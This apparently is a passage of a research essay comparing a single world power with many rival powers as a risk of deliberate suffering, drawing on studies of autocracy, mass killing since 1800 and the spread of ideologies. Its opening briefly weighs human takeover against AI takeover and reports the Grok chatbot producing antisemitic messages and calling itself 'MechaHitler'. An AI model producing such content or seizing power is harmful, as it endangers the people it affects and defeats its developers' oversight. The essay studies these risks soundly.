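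Davidson may also be too confident in machines. Althaus and Baumann share DiGiovanni's worry that training might reward cruel traits, as evolution sometimes did. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". A chatbot's messages are weak evidence about what a machine would do if it controlled the world, but the incident shows that developers do not always get the character they want.

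Readers who replied to the original post, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, disagreed with Davidson mainly about extinction. Several still preferred a human ruler, because an AI would be more likely to kill everyone and a bad human regime might eventually improve. One of them thought almost nothing except eternal torture was as bad as extinction. Another reader would prefer extinction to human rulers willing to inflict severe suffering. The objection about extinction therefore leaves Davidson's claim about cruelty largely unanswered. Someone who worries most about deliberate suffering has more reason to fear a human sole ruler than someone who worries most about survival.

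### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Even if character matters this much, it is hard to choose rulers by it, because people often misjudge it. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. His successor, Winston Churchill, said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. President Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomacy, but Althaus and Baumann conclude that many people fail to recognise malevolence, especially when ideology or patriotism affects their judgement.

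The most dangerous people may be the hardest to identify. Researchers often study psychopaths in prison, where impulsive ones are likely to end up. A malevolent person with charm and self-control has no reason to see a therapist and may never be convicted. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people cannot cheat, perhaps ones that measure how the brain responds to seeing someone in pain. No reliable test of this kind existed when they wrote.

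Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Malevolent people would then make up about 0.2% of those who pass, down from 1% of all candidates. But about 50 of the roughly 58 people who fail would not be malevolent. If the malevolent candidates are good at deception and the test catches only 2 of them, they would still make up more than 0.8% of those who pass. A government could also misuse such a test to brand its opponents psychopaths. This would be worst under a single power, because no foreign psychologist could contradict the result.

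Choosing rulers at random requires no test for malevolence. Althaus and Baumann observe that people who get power by lottery or inheritance are as likely to be malevolent as the general population. Random selection would therefore be better than competition for office if competition favours ruthless people, but worse if elections weed them out. It would be a reckless way to pick one absolute ruler. It would be much safer for a council of several hundred, since sadists would almost never form a majority, though more experienced officials might easily manipulate the council.

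### Sovereignty and its dangers

According to the argument from institutions, some bad people will always get power, so it matters what the rules would let them do with it. One simple rule would give everyone a share of the world to run as they like. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a 2018 suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill to divide the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. MacAskill now seems less hopeful about such proposals.

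This division looks fair, and it would prevent anyone from ruling everything. But it would also give fanatics unchecked power over their own shares. If only one person in a million used their share for torture, that would be 10,000 people, who would together control ten million galaxies. Trade might not help, because fanatics often see compromise as a betrayal of sacred values.

The paper argues that deciding together on shared outcomes is safer, because fanatics will most likely remain a minority and the others could outvote them and probably block the worst outcomes. It roughly estimates that 6 to 12% of people alive today are ideological fanatics, but this figure relies on surveys about violence and depends heavily on the cutoff for counting someone as a fanatic.

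A small minority can grow quickly. In Germany the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933. They were bitter enemies and would never have agreed on a common programme, but they could make parliamentary government unworkable without one. Making decisions jointly protects people much better from a fixed minority of fanatics than from two fanatical movements that strengthen each other.

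A majority might also support cruelty without being fanatical. According to the paper, people who care about the truth may not clearly outnumber those who don't. In the World Values Survey, over 50% of respondents in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan agreed that their own religion was the only acceptable one. Most people who believe this don't want to torture anyone, but some might hesitate to vote against a punishment their clergy called sacred.

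### Blocs and vetoes

Fanatics can get some of what they want without winning a vote. The paper warns that they could use their votes to bargain for harmful concessions, or to make parts of their worldview respectable. For example, a world assembly of 100 seats might have two moderate parties with 45 each and a fanatical party with 10. A simple majority takes 51 votes, so any two of the three parties can form one. If the moderates refuse to work together, the fanatics can offer their votes to whichever party promises more, and they have as much bargaining power as either moderate party. They might ask for control of the prisons, or for a region where the common laws do not apply.

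Requiring a larger majority can remove this leverage. If a law needs 67 votes, a moderate party and the fanatics together have only 55, so the moderate parties have to negotiate with each other. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that supermajority rules might help for this reason, but adds that they could let minorities veto outcomes that would be very good by most people's standards. The ten fanatics could block a law with 24 allies if the threshold were 67, or on their own if it were 95.

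Whether a veto protects victims depends on which rules apply when nothing can pass. Suppose the founding charter bans torture and changing it takes 67 of 100 votes. Then 34 decent members can keep the ban. If the charter doesn't mention torture and each region makes its own laws, 34 members can block a ban. The voting rule is the same in both cases, so the content of the charter may matter more than the voting threshold.

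In line with this reasoning, the paper suggests that the most important provision of any founding charter for a spacefaring civilisation would be a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. People would make this one decision jointly, at the start, and it would be hard to reverse. They could still govern themselves in most other respects.

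To be even-handed, the charter proposed in the paper would probably also forbid acts that are extremely bad according to other moral views, including those of fanatics, unless there were very strong reasons to allow them. The paper's example is burning holy books for no good reason. This rule might make it easier for believers to accept the charter. But if fanatics can get protection from whatever they consider unbearable, they have a reason to find more things unbearable, especially heresy.

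Someone would also have to interpret the law. A regime that ran brutal prisons could claim that the suffering there was not extreme, or that the prisoners had accepted it by breaking the law. It could also deny that digital minds were sentient. A court could settle such disputes, but its judges would then have much of the power the charter was supposed to keep from any one group.

### How the number of powers affects who rules

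If the number of powers affects what kind of people become rulers, then number and character have to be considered together. Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that upheaval, especially revolution, favours malevolent people, whereas democracies select more trustworthy leaders. If so, the character of a single power's first ruler would depend partly on how that power formed.

Rivalry between powers can also help fanatics gain power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that most fanatical rulers came to power through violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. The paper's crude analysis found that more than 70% of the major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great power conflicts or as a direct result of them. If great power conflicts cause revolutions, and fanatics win many of those revolutions, a divided world would keep producing fanatical rulers.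 A single power that kept the peace would remove this route to power.

The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of revolutions would have fallen in such periods anyway. The two world wars and the Cold War covered much of the century. The figure also provides no comparison with a single power, which could still have revolutions.

Power may also corrupt the people who hold it. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that it tends to, and accept that many autocrats may become more malevolent on their way to the top. If so, choosing a decent person to rule the world would not be enough.

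A reader who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* used a similar argument against its whole approach. The reader blamed the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism on imbalances of power. In the reader's account, the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions and did not consider its enemies evil, but conquered them because it could. The reader concluded that preventing another Hitler would not stop a conqueror like Genghis Khan.

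One of the paper's authors replied that the values of the strongest power matter most. The author described the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had an extreme advantage, as one of the most peaceful periods in terms of wars between states and mass atrocities. The author also saw no reason why someone who only wanted to conquer would inflict extreme suffering forever. The historical example is doubtful, because the Rwandan genocide took place in 1994 and the United States never controlled Russia or China. The point about motives is stronger, because conquerors who want only land and obedience have no use for endless torture, even though they can kill enormous numbers of people.

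The reader answered that a benevolent power may not stay benevolent. To keep it benevolent, other people must be able to influence it against its will, which means having power over it. This is a good objection to relying on character alone, particularly over thousands of years. But it does not show that the world needs several independent states, since courts, voters and regional governments inside a single power might exert the same influence.

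### Who would enforce a joint decision

Joint decisions protect people only if someone can make a cruel minority obey them. The institutions that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* would build on, such as the United Nations Human Rights Council and the International Criminal Court, enforce human rights very imperfectly. The paper leaves open how anyone would monitor and enforce a ban across intergalactic space.

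It also matters who writes the rules. According to the paper, whoever first develops a superintelligence that reliably follows their wishes would probably have extraordinary bargaining power over any founding charter. If those people were fanatics, they could leave out the ban on cruelty or exempt their own territory from it. So even if good institutions made the character of later rulers less important, those institutions would depend heavily on the founders' character.

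Cruel people could capture an effective enforcer in any of the ways they could capture a world government. If cruel rulers would otherwise hold 5% of the world, and captors could use the enforcer to impose cruelty everywhere, the enforcer would be worth having only if the chance of capture was below 5%. Limiting the enforcer's powers would make a higher risk acceptable. If captors left the original 5% under cruel rule and could extend cruelty to only another tenth of the world, the threshold would rise to one in three.

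Such limits are hard to combine with the enforcer's task, because a force able to defeat any cruel power could probably also defeat most of the governments meant to supervise it. Those governments could keep enough weapons to resist it together, but a cruel government among them would then be armed too.

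## Has concentrated power had more extreme results?

Economists have tested a version of the variance argument on states. In a dictatorship, one person or party makes most of the important decisions, while a democracy divides them among voters, parliaments and courts. If concentrated power leads to extremes, dictatorships should produce more than their share of both the best and the worst results. Most of this research is about economic growth, because statisticians have measured it in most countries for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for deliberate suffering, and the closest substitute is a count of people killed in mass violence since 1800.

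### Why centralised organisations should vary more

Concentrated power might have more extreme results partly because powerful people choose the people around them. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models an organisation with good and bad managers. When a good manager makes an appointment, the new manager is good with probability q1. When a bad manager makes it, the probability is lower, q2. In the centralised version, one boss fills every post, including the boss's own when it falls vacant. In the decentralised version, each manager chooses only their own successor. The long-run average share of good managers is q2/(1 − q1 + q2) in both versions, because centralising changes who makes the appointments but not how well each type of manager makes them.

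The spread does change. Suppose q1 is 0.9, q2 is 0.3 and there are ten posts, so an average of 7.5 managers are good. If each manager chooses their own successor, the standard deviation is 1.4 managers, and the chance that all ten are bad at a given time is about one in a million. If one boss chooses all ten, the standard deviation is 2.8 and the chance that all ten are bad is about 0.7%, because a bad boss can fill every post badly at once. The chance that all ten are good also rises, from 6% to 26%.

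Dividing power narrows the spread of outcomes only to the extent that the powerholders turn out good or bad independently, and they are much less independent if they share a boss. In this example, results under ten managers who owe their jobs to one person vary about as much as results under two or three independent managers who share the work equally. A world council of several hundred members would therefore offer little protection against extreme results if one faction had appointed all of them.

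Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, applies the same reasoning as the basic model to whole societies. Sah compares a country to a fortune divided among investment managers of unequal ability. A highly centralised society may get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew, under whom Singapore grew rich, or one like Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

Sah points out that one bad dictator can set a society back so far that it takes many years to recover. A wider spread of outcomes can therefore lower average performance over time, and he does not claim that centralised and decentralised societies do equally well on average. Defenders of centralised rule reply that a society which depends on a few people will select them more carefully, as imperial China tried to do with its examinations for officials. Sah doubts that this helps much, partly because candidates learn to pass the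 test and partly because nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need. The second reason applies less to cruelty, which is undesirable in a ruler at any time, but cruelty is hard to detect.

### Growth under autocrats and democrats

The growth figures fit Sah's conjecture. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) found in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* that growth varied more in autocracies, both between countries and within each country over time. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. In Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, Caplan cites their result as a variance 4.5 times larger in dictatorships, or about twice the standard deviation. He thinks the Communist bloc's official figures look bogus in hindsight and that correcting them would widen the gap.

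*Democracy versus dictatorship?*, a study of growth episodes, lists five papers published between 1996 and 2011 that also found less volatile growth in democracies. *Democracy and Policy Stability* offers a finding that may explain this. Democracies change their fiscal and trade policies less from year to year, as one would expect if more people have to agree to a change. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, reports that the literature finds no robust difference in average growth between democracies and autocracies. The simple theory predicts this combination of similar averages and a wider spread under concentrated power.

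Easterly, however, disputes the usual explanation that growth varies more among autocracies because some autocrats are brilliant and others terrible. If that were right, growth would differ mainly from one ruler to the next. He found that it varied far more within each ruler's term than between rulers, and that this gap was even larger in autocracies than in democracies. Fast growth under an autocrat also tended to fall back towards the average. Lasting differences between countries explained little of autocracies' extra variance either.

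He thinks a better explanation is that democracies are better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a collapse in the price of a major export. Even that is uncertain, because autocracies are more often poor, at war, dependent on commodities and bad at collecting statistics, and any of these could make their growth figures vary more. Once Easterly controlled for such factors, autocracy no longer reliably predicted higher variance.

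This matters because the argument about a single power is about rulers' values. If a country grows by 9% one year and shrinks by 5% the next under the same dictator, that adds a lot to the variance but isn't evidence of how much it matters who the dictator is.

### When leaders die in office

A ruler's influence is hard to measure by comparing one ruler with the next, because economic trouble often causes the change of ruler. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died this way, and 57 of those deaths had usable growth figures before and after. Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with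 the average in the five years after.

Jones and Olken could classify 29 of the dead leaders as autocrats and 22 as democrats. After autocrats died, the variance of changes in growth was 62% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce, while after democrats died it was no higher than usual. They estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Growth rose sharply after some deaths. China's went from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards, and Mozambique's went from -7.7% a year under Samora Machel to 2.4%. Across all 57 deaths, though, growth was about as likely to get worse as better, and the average did not rise.

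The result supports the claim that concentrated power makes individuals matter more, and the study's design makes it much better evidence than a list of famous dictators. But the sample is small. The effect was clearest among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties.

It also did not hold up when the data were revised. Jones and Olken took their growth figures from the Penn World Table, a standard collection that economists revise every few years. *Is Newer Better?* (2009) repeated the analysis with the next version of the table, and the pattern reversed. The deaths of autocrats no longer had a significant effect on growth at any of the three timings tested, while the deaths of democrats did at two of them. However, nine of the thirteen prominent growth studies that the paper re-examined came out much the same.

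*Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) assesses leaders by economic growth, using a method that education researchers use to assess teachers by test scores. A teacher whose pupils do well one year may have had a good class, so the method gives the teacher only part of the credit, and less of it when the scores are noisier. Average growth during a leader's term had a standard deviation 1.5 times as large under autocrats as under democrats, but much of the difference came from short-term noise and from features of the country.

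The results depended on the data and the method. With one version of the Penn World Table, the true quality of leaders varied by about one percentage point of growth among both autocrats and democrats. With a newer version, it varied by 1.5 points among autocrats and 1 among democrats, but another standard method put the autocrats' figure close to zero. In a later version of the paper, Easterly and Pennings found that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely than elected leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth.

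Autocrats may still affect growth. In Jones and Olken's data, yearly growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would typically move a five-year average by about 2.7 points. That makes an effect of one or two points hard to detect. It may also be a mistake to treat all autocracies alike. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, stresses how widely they differ, and Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, criticise studies that compare democracies with autocracies as a single group. Their title suggests that they are concerned with the harm from rule by one person, as opposed to a party or a junta. If personal rule lowers growth on average, then concentrating power affects average growth as well as its spread.

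Economic growth is an awkward proxy for cruelty. A dictator can order arrests but not growth, so a ruler's character probably affects imprisonment far more than national income. Jones and Olken also looked at violence, using a scale of armed conflict from no conflict to major war, and found no unusual changes after leaders died. But wars are too rare for a sample of this size to show much, and the scale leaves out peacetime torture and executions, which a cruel ruler's death might affect most.

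### Mass killing since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* has the best available count of deliberate harm. It sorts deaths from intentional mass violence since 1800, including wars, by the type of regime responsible. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths (153 million), other authoritarian regimes for 30% (76 million), and democracies for less than 3%. Rebels and other non-government groups presumably account for most of the rest.

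The paper places regimes on a scale from open to closed. A liberal democracy has competitive elections, civil liberties and checks on its government. An authoritarian regime concentrates power in one leader or party but leaves people some private freedom. A totalitarian regime also imposes an ideology on everyone, mobilises the population and abolishes nearly all private life, as Stalin's Soviet Union did.

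The paper lists 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68%, an average of 18 million each, compared with 0.8 million for each of the others. The shares by regime type therefore depend on how a few events are classified. Moving one average-sized event from the top ten into another category would shift the percentages by about seven points. That could easily turn 60% into 53%, but it would take several such changes to make totalitarian regimes look no worse than the rest.

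The authors say they are not historians and remain unsure about many of their classifications. They also made debatable choices about where one event ends and the next begins, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. They consider the death toll of the Dungan Revolt, a nineteenth-century uprising in China, especially uncertain. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because one reason scholars call a regime totalitarian is that it terrorised its people.

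A bigger problem is that the percentages don't adjust for how many people lived under each type of regime, or for how long. Suppose 10% of all the years people have lived since 1800 were under totalitarian rule, 65% under other authoritarian rule and 25% in democracies. Totalitarian regimes would then have killed at about 50 times the rate of democracies, and other authoritarian regimes at about 4 times. But democracy was rare for much of the period. If the democratic share was only 10%, the other authoritarian share 80% and the totalitarian share still 10%, totalitarian regimes would still have killed at 20 times the democratic rate, but other authoritarian regimes at only about 1.25 times.

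These shares are guesses, but totalitarian regimes were far deadlier on any plausible assumption. The count does not include the figures needed to tell whether an ordinary dictatorship is much deadlier than a democracy. Many autocrats were unremarkable and a few were catastrophic, which is roughly what the variance argument predicts, at least for bad outcomes.

It is less clear that concentrated power caused the killing. Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power, and the paper argues that fanatics need totalitarian states because they can hardly give the vote to people they think deserve extermination. If so, murderous aims led to concentrated power as well as the other way round, and the death tolls don't show what would happen if an ordinary person became dictator. They still bear on p1, the chance that a single power is cruel, because p1 depends on what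 kind of people seek and win such power.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The starting date excludes some of the largest cases of deliberate harm. The Atlantic slave trade and the Arab slave trade each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800. The merchants and planters responsible usually wanted profit, and many lived under governments that were fairly open by the standards of the time. Including those centuries would probably reduce the share of deaths due to totalitarian regimes and fanaticism.

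The count also excludes famines that nobody intended. This is reasonable for a study of intentions, though it is hard to say whether a famine was intended when a government keeps seizing grain from people it knows are starving. The paper leaves out animals too, though it calls factory farming arguably the greatest moral catastrophe today.

Death counts leave out suffering that does not kill, which is their most serious gap for the question of deliberate suffering. North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far fewer than the great massacres. Yet nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and all of them live under the threat of the camps. A regime that tortured people but kept them alive would look almost harmless in a table of deaths. The worst future that s-risk researchers imagine is of this kind, so death counts may be least informative about the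 most important outcomes.

The count also overstates deliberate suffering because it includes soldiers who died in battle. The generals who sent them to fight mostly wanted to win and had no interest in the soldiers' pain. The armies meant to kill, but few of these deaths fit the definition of deliberate suffering as closely as the Great Purge, in which Stalin's police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to treason they hadn't committed.

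Sorting deaths by the killers' government can also hide who else was responsible. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States. A tally by regime type that attributed these deaths only to Indonesia would omit the role of the United States, a democracy.

### Rivals, wars and imbalances of power

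None of these regimes ruled the world, and their rivals prevented some deaths but contributed to others. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, who would otherwise have killed many more people. But at least six of the ten worst events were wars or revolts, or took place during them: the First World War, the three entries for the Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt. The paper attributes the First World War mainly to geopolitical competition, which is a danger of having many powers rather than one.

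Uniting people under one government would not necessarily have prevented such wars. The Taiping Rebellion, one of the deadliest wars in history, killed over 20 million people inside the Chinese empire, which then governed about a third of humanity. For most of its subjects, the empire was the closest thing to a single power they would ever encounter. A self-proclaimed messiah led the rebels in a holy war against "demons".

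Stalin and Mao, by contrast, killed millions of their own subjects in peacetime, though Stalin used foreign enemies as a pretext. Stalin's purges and Mao's campaigns are the best historical evidence for what a totalitarian world government might do, since they show that a regime can find victims among its own subjects.

The toll also depended on the size of the country. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people, a larger share than Mao killed in China, but far fewer people in total because Cambodia is small. Cambodia's borders kept the Khmer Rouge away from nearly everyone outside the country. This fits the assumption that a cruel power does harm roughly in proportion to its territory.

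Another explanation is that people commit atrocities, whatever their beliefs, when they are much stronger than their victims. The reader who blamed the Mongol and colonial conquests on imbalances of power held this view. The author who replied put more weight on the values of the strongest power.

The count since 1800 cannot settle this dispute, because it begins long after the Mongols and after Europeans had conquered most of the Americas. Among the later cases, the Congo Free State fits the reader's explanation best. King Leopold II of Belgium ran it as his private property and killed millions of people, mainly out of greed. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch and had to work with a parliament, and he did nothing comparable to the Belgians. Since the same man ruled both countries, the difference must lie largely in what he was able to do and to whom, though colonial racism surely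 also made him and his agents more willing to do it.

The First World War fits this explanation badly, since the two alliances were evenly enough matched to fight for four years. The explanation may also be too broad. Killers are stronger than their victims in nearly every massacre, so an imbalance of power explains why the killing was possible but not why some strong states massacre people and others leave them alone. Values must be part of the explanation for that difference, as the author's reply implies.

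If imbalance is even part of the explanation, that counts against a single power whose subjects cannot resist it. A world government with a monopoly on force would have a greater advantage over its victims than any state has ever had. But the conquests the reader had in mind were of weaker neighbours, and a world government would have none. The danger of conquest would be greatest earlier, while one power was pulling ahead and the others were still independent.

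### Whether the good extreme is visible too

Concentrated power has had more extreme results in economic growth. Autocracies are among both the best and the worst performers, though their rulers deserve less credit than they usually get. Easterly and Pennings found a few autocrats who seem to have been good for growth whichever data they used, including Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea and Emílio Médici of Brazil. But troops under Chun's control massacred protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980, and Médici's security forces tortured political prisoners.

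The two Koreas show how much the results of concentrated power can vary. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats them almost as a natural experiment: they separated in the mid-twentieth century, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer and much freer. South Korea is a democracy today, but it was a dictatorship for much of that time, so for several decades the comparison was between two autocracies, one vastly worse than the other. Sah names one of South Korea's dictators, Park Chung-hee, as an example of a ruler who did well.

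Extremely good results are harder to see with deliberate harm, because the amount of harm can't fall below zero. The best a ruler can do for their own people is to torture and massacre nobody, and many ordinary democracies already avoid massacres. When an autocrat does reduce cruelty dramatically, it is usually a predecessor's cruelty, as when Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers.

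This floor matters for the variance argument. If concentrating power left the average amount of mass killing unchanged, autocracies would not kill at a higher average rate, relative to population, than democracies. Democracies account for under 3% of the deaths, so autocracies did kill at a higher average rate unless democracies governed a similarly small share of humanity over the period. The historical record of deliberate harm is therefore better evidence about the chance of cruelty than about spread, and it suggests that p is higher where one person or party decides alone.

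However, that compares ways of governing a state, not numbers of states, so it counts as much against twenty dictators as against one. At the good extreme, a single power would stop cruelty everywhere at once. No government has ever had that much reach, so there are no historical examples from which to estimate how often this would happen.

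## Do rival powers want different things?

Dividing the world among many powers makes extreme outcomes less likely only if the powers do not all turn cruel at the same time. Unlike Sah and Stiglitz's managers, rival governments have no common boss to make them alike, but they may share a religion, copy a successful neighbour or go through the same economic crisis.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two powers. It is 0 if they turn cruel independently, and 1 if they are always all cruel or all decent. With N equal powers, each with probability p of being cruel, the variance of total suffering is

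p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance for independent powers. The second part appears because each power's cruelty now tends to coincide with that of the N − 1 others. A smaller number of independent powers would produce the same variance, and that effective number is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Twenty powers therefore count as about four if the correlation ρ is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. Adding more powers barely raises this effective number, because it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

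Expected suffering is still p, but the chances of particular outcomes change, depending on how the correlation arises. In the simplest case, some common influence makes all the powers turn out the same way with probability ρ, and otherwise they turn out independently. The results below are for twenty powers and p = 0.05.

| Correlation | Effective number of powers | At least one is cruel | All twenty are cruel |
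|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 52% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 35% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

If rival powers' values are correlated, it is more likely that all of them are cruel, but also more likely that none are. Correlation is therefore worse if the main fear is cruel rule over the whole world, and better if even one permanently cruel territory would count as a catastrophe.

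Correlation can also raise expected suffering by lowering r, the share of harm that people avert, because victims of a cruel power then have fewer decent neighbours who might take them in or intervene. If one power is cruel, the chance that any particular neighbour is cruel too is p + ρ(1 − p). That is 5% for independent powers, 24% if ρ is 0.2 and about 53% if ρ is 0.5. Correlation also makes cruel majorities more likely in joint decisions. In an assembly of twenty members, a cruel majority arises less than once in a billion cases if the members are independent, but about 1% of the time if the correlation is 0.2.

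Powers can have the same chance of turning cruel without being correlated. Twenty fair dice all have the same chance of showing a six, but you can't predict one die's result from the others. Powers are correlated if something could raise or lower the chance for all of them at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new ideology or technology will give each power a separate 50% chance of turning cruel, and a 90% chance that none will turn cruel. Each power's overall chance is 5%, but the correlation between any two powers is about 0.47, so twenty powers count as two independent ones.

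### When shared values amount to a single power

If ρ is 1, the effective number of powers is one, however many governments there are. Bostrom similarly remarks that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together form a singleton, which would not need a common government.

But powers can be equally cruel without wanting the same things. Two empires might both believe in enslaving peoples they consider inferior, and each might consider the other inferior. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in 1939 and were at war less than two years later. Powers like these would not form a singleton in Bostrom's sense. They would be as likely as a single tyrant to make the whole world cruel, and their subjects would also suffer from the wars and threats between them.

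Convergence would be welcome if rival powers came to agree that cruelty is wrong. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers several reasons why values might converge. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, so better social science would reduce them. If people can discover objective moral truths, as they discover the laws of physics, future people may come to agree on them. Even without such truths, people who reflected carefully on their values might reach similar conclusions. Wealth could also make selfish conflicts less important, since people who already have plenty gain little by taking more.

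Assadi treats all of these as possibilities, not predictions. The argument from wealth, for example, depends on a fact about human psychology that could change. It also applies least to people who want to punish the wicked without limit, because they never have enough. And national values diverged between 1981 and 2022 in surveys of 76 countries, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world.

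### Torture and slavery among rivals

For centuries, European governments that often fought one another treated prisoners in similar ways. From the thirteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe tortured suspects to get confessions, under rules adapted from Roman law. Governments also devised agonising executions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists burning alive, the English practice of hanging, drawing and quartering, and China's *lingchi*, in which executioners slowly cut the victim to pieces.

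These similarities probably have more than one explanation. European states shared a church and a legal tradition, so their use of torture was correlated in the strict sense. Medieval China had little contact with Europe but also used cruel punishments, which suggests that the inclination to cruelty was common everywhere. That would make p high, but not necessarily ρ.

Slavery spread partly because of rivalry between powers. Portugal, Spain, Britain, France and the Netherlands fought repeated wars, and all of them shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. British defenders of the trade argued that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over. Slavery is weaker evidence about deliberate cruelty than torture is, but the floggings and mutilations used to keep slaves working were deliberate, and they were common in all five empires.

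The abolition of slavery shows the advantage of having several independent states. The breakaway republic of Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and Denmark's ban on the slave trade took effect in 1803. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, then used treaties, payments and naval patrols to press other countries to do the same. Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade in 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its harbours, but did not free its slaves until 1888. Ending judicial torture took less force. Prussia largely abolished it in 1740, Austria followed in 1776 and France in the 1780s, as the same reforming ideas influenced their rulers.

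A world government in 1750 would probably have allowed both torture and slavery, and no independent state could have set a better example. But reformers who won over such a government could have ended both practices everywhere at once, instead of waiting for holdouts such as Brazil. Abolition also owed a good deal to Britain's naval supremacy. If several equally strong navies had protected their countries' slave traders, the ban on the slave trade might have spread much more slowly.

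### Waves of fascism, communism and democracy

Ideologies spread quickly between the two world wars. Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922 and Hitler in Germany in 1933, and fascist movements appeared in most European countries. By the early 1940s, Nazi Germany controlled most of Europe, Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, and imperial Japan was conquering much of Asia. When communism later reached its peak, communist governments ruled more than a third of humanity.

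The political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains such waves by sudden changes in the power of leading states. His book *Aftershocks*, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), describes three ways in which a rising power's system spreads. The rising power may impose the system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It may support the system with money, as the United States did through Marshall Plan aid to Western Europe. Other countries may also imitate a system that seems to work. The Great Depression discredited the American model, while Germany's fast recovery in the 1930s gave the Nazis prestige abroad.

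An earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky 2014), reports statistical tests in which shifts of power among leading states helped explain the waves of democracy, fascism and communism, independently of conditions within each country and diffusion between countries. However, one reviewer of *Aftershocks* points out that Germany was an odd kind of rising power, since it never overtook the United States during the 1930s. Another asks whether political change within countries also causes shifts in power, since it partly caused the Soviet collapse.

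A cruel system can spread because one power imposes it on other countries or because other governments imitate it. Communist Poland was largely an extension of Stalin's power, so counting it as a separate power would exaggerate how divided the world was. Imitation is a more serious problem for the argument that many powers are safer, because truly independent governments may choose the same cruel system.

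Democracy has spread in waves too. According to *International Context of Democratization*, only about 5% of states were democracies in 1816, but after several advances and retreats, democracies outnumbered autocracies by the end of the 1990s. Democracies reached 55% of countries in 2010, but by 2019 autocracies were the majority again.

Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, tested whether simple contagion could produce this pattern. In his model, a country usually changes slowly, but a coup, a revolution or the death of a ruler starts a period in which it can change fast. It may then move towards democracy or autocracy. Changes in its region and the world affect the direction it takes and the chance of further upheaval. Governments then become more stable as they age. Randahl ran the model 1,000 times for all independent countries from 1789 to 2023. The simulated histories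 had about as many waves as the real one, with changes of similar size over ten-year periods. A decline like the present one was rare in the simulations but not implausible.

Large waves can therefore arise even if the underlying causes of democracy and autocracy never change. The model does not prove that past waves arose this way, because other processes might fit the same history. It also gives little reason to expect the world to keep getting freer. When Randahl continued the simulations to 2100, the world ended up more democratic than in 2023 in only 45% of simulations, and in 34% it never regained its 2011 peak.

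Neighbouring countries seem to have a real but modest influence on each other's level of democracy. *Diffusion is no Illusion* found that between 1972 and 1996, countries tended to move towards the average level of democracy among their neighbours, and in the same direction as most of the world. Leeson and Dean's *The Democratic Domino Theory* studied more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000 and found that a country "catches" only about 11% of the average change in its neighbours' level of democracy.

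This 11% helps to show where correlation comes from, although it is not ρ itself. If the neighbours' average score for democracy falls by 10 points, a country's own score falls by about 1.1. Suppose a depression or a great war directly lowers every country's score by 10 points. Even if countries keep passing on 11% of each change to one another, the total fall is only about 11.2 points, so contagion adds little to the original shock. Shocks that hit every country may therefore be a more important source of correlation than influence from neighbours, and distance gives no protection against them.

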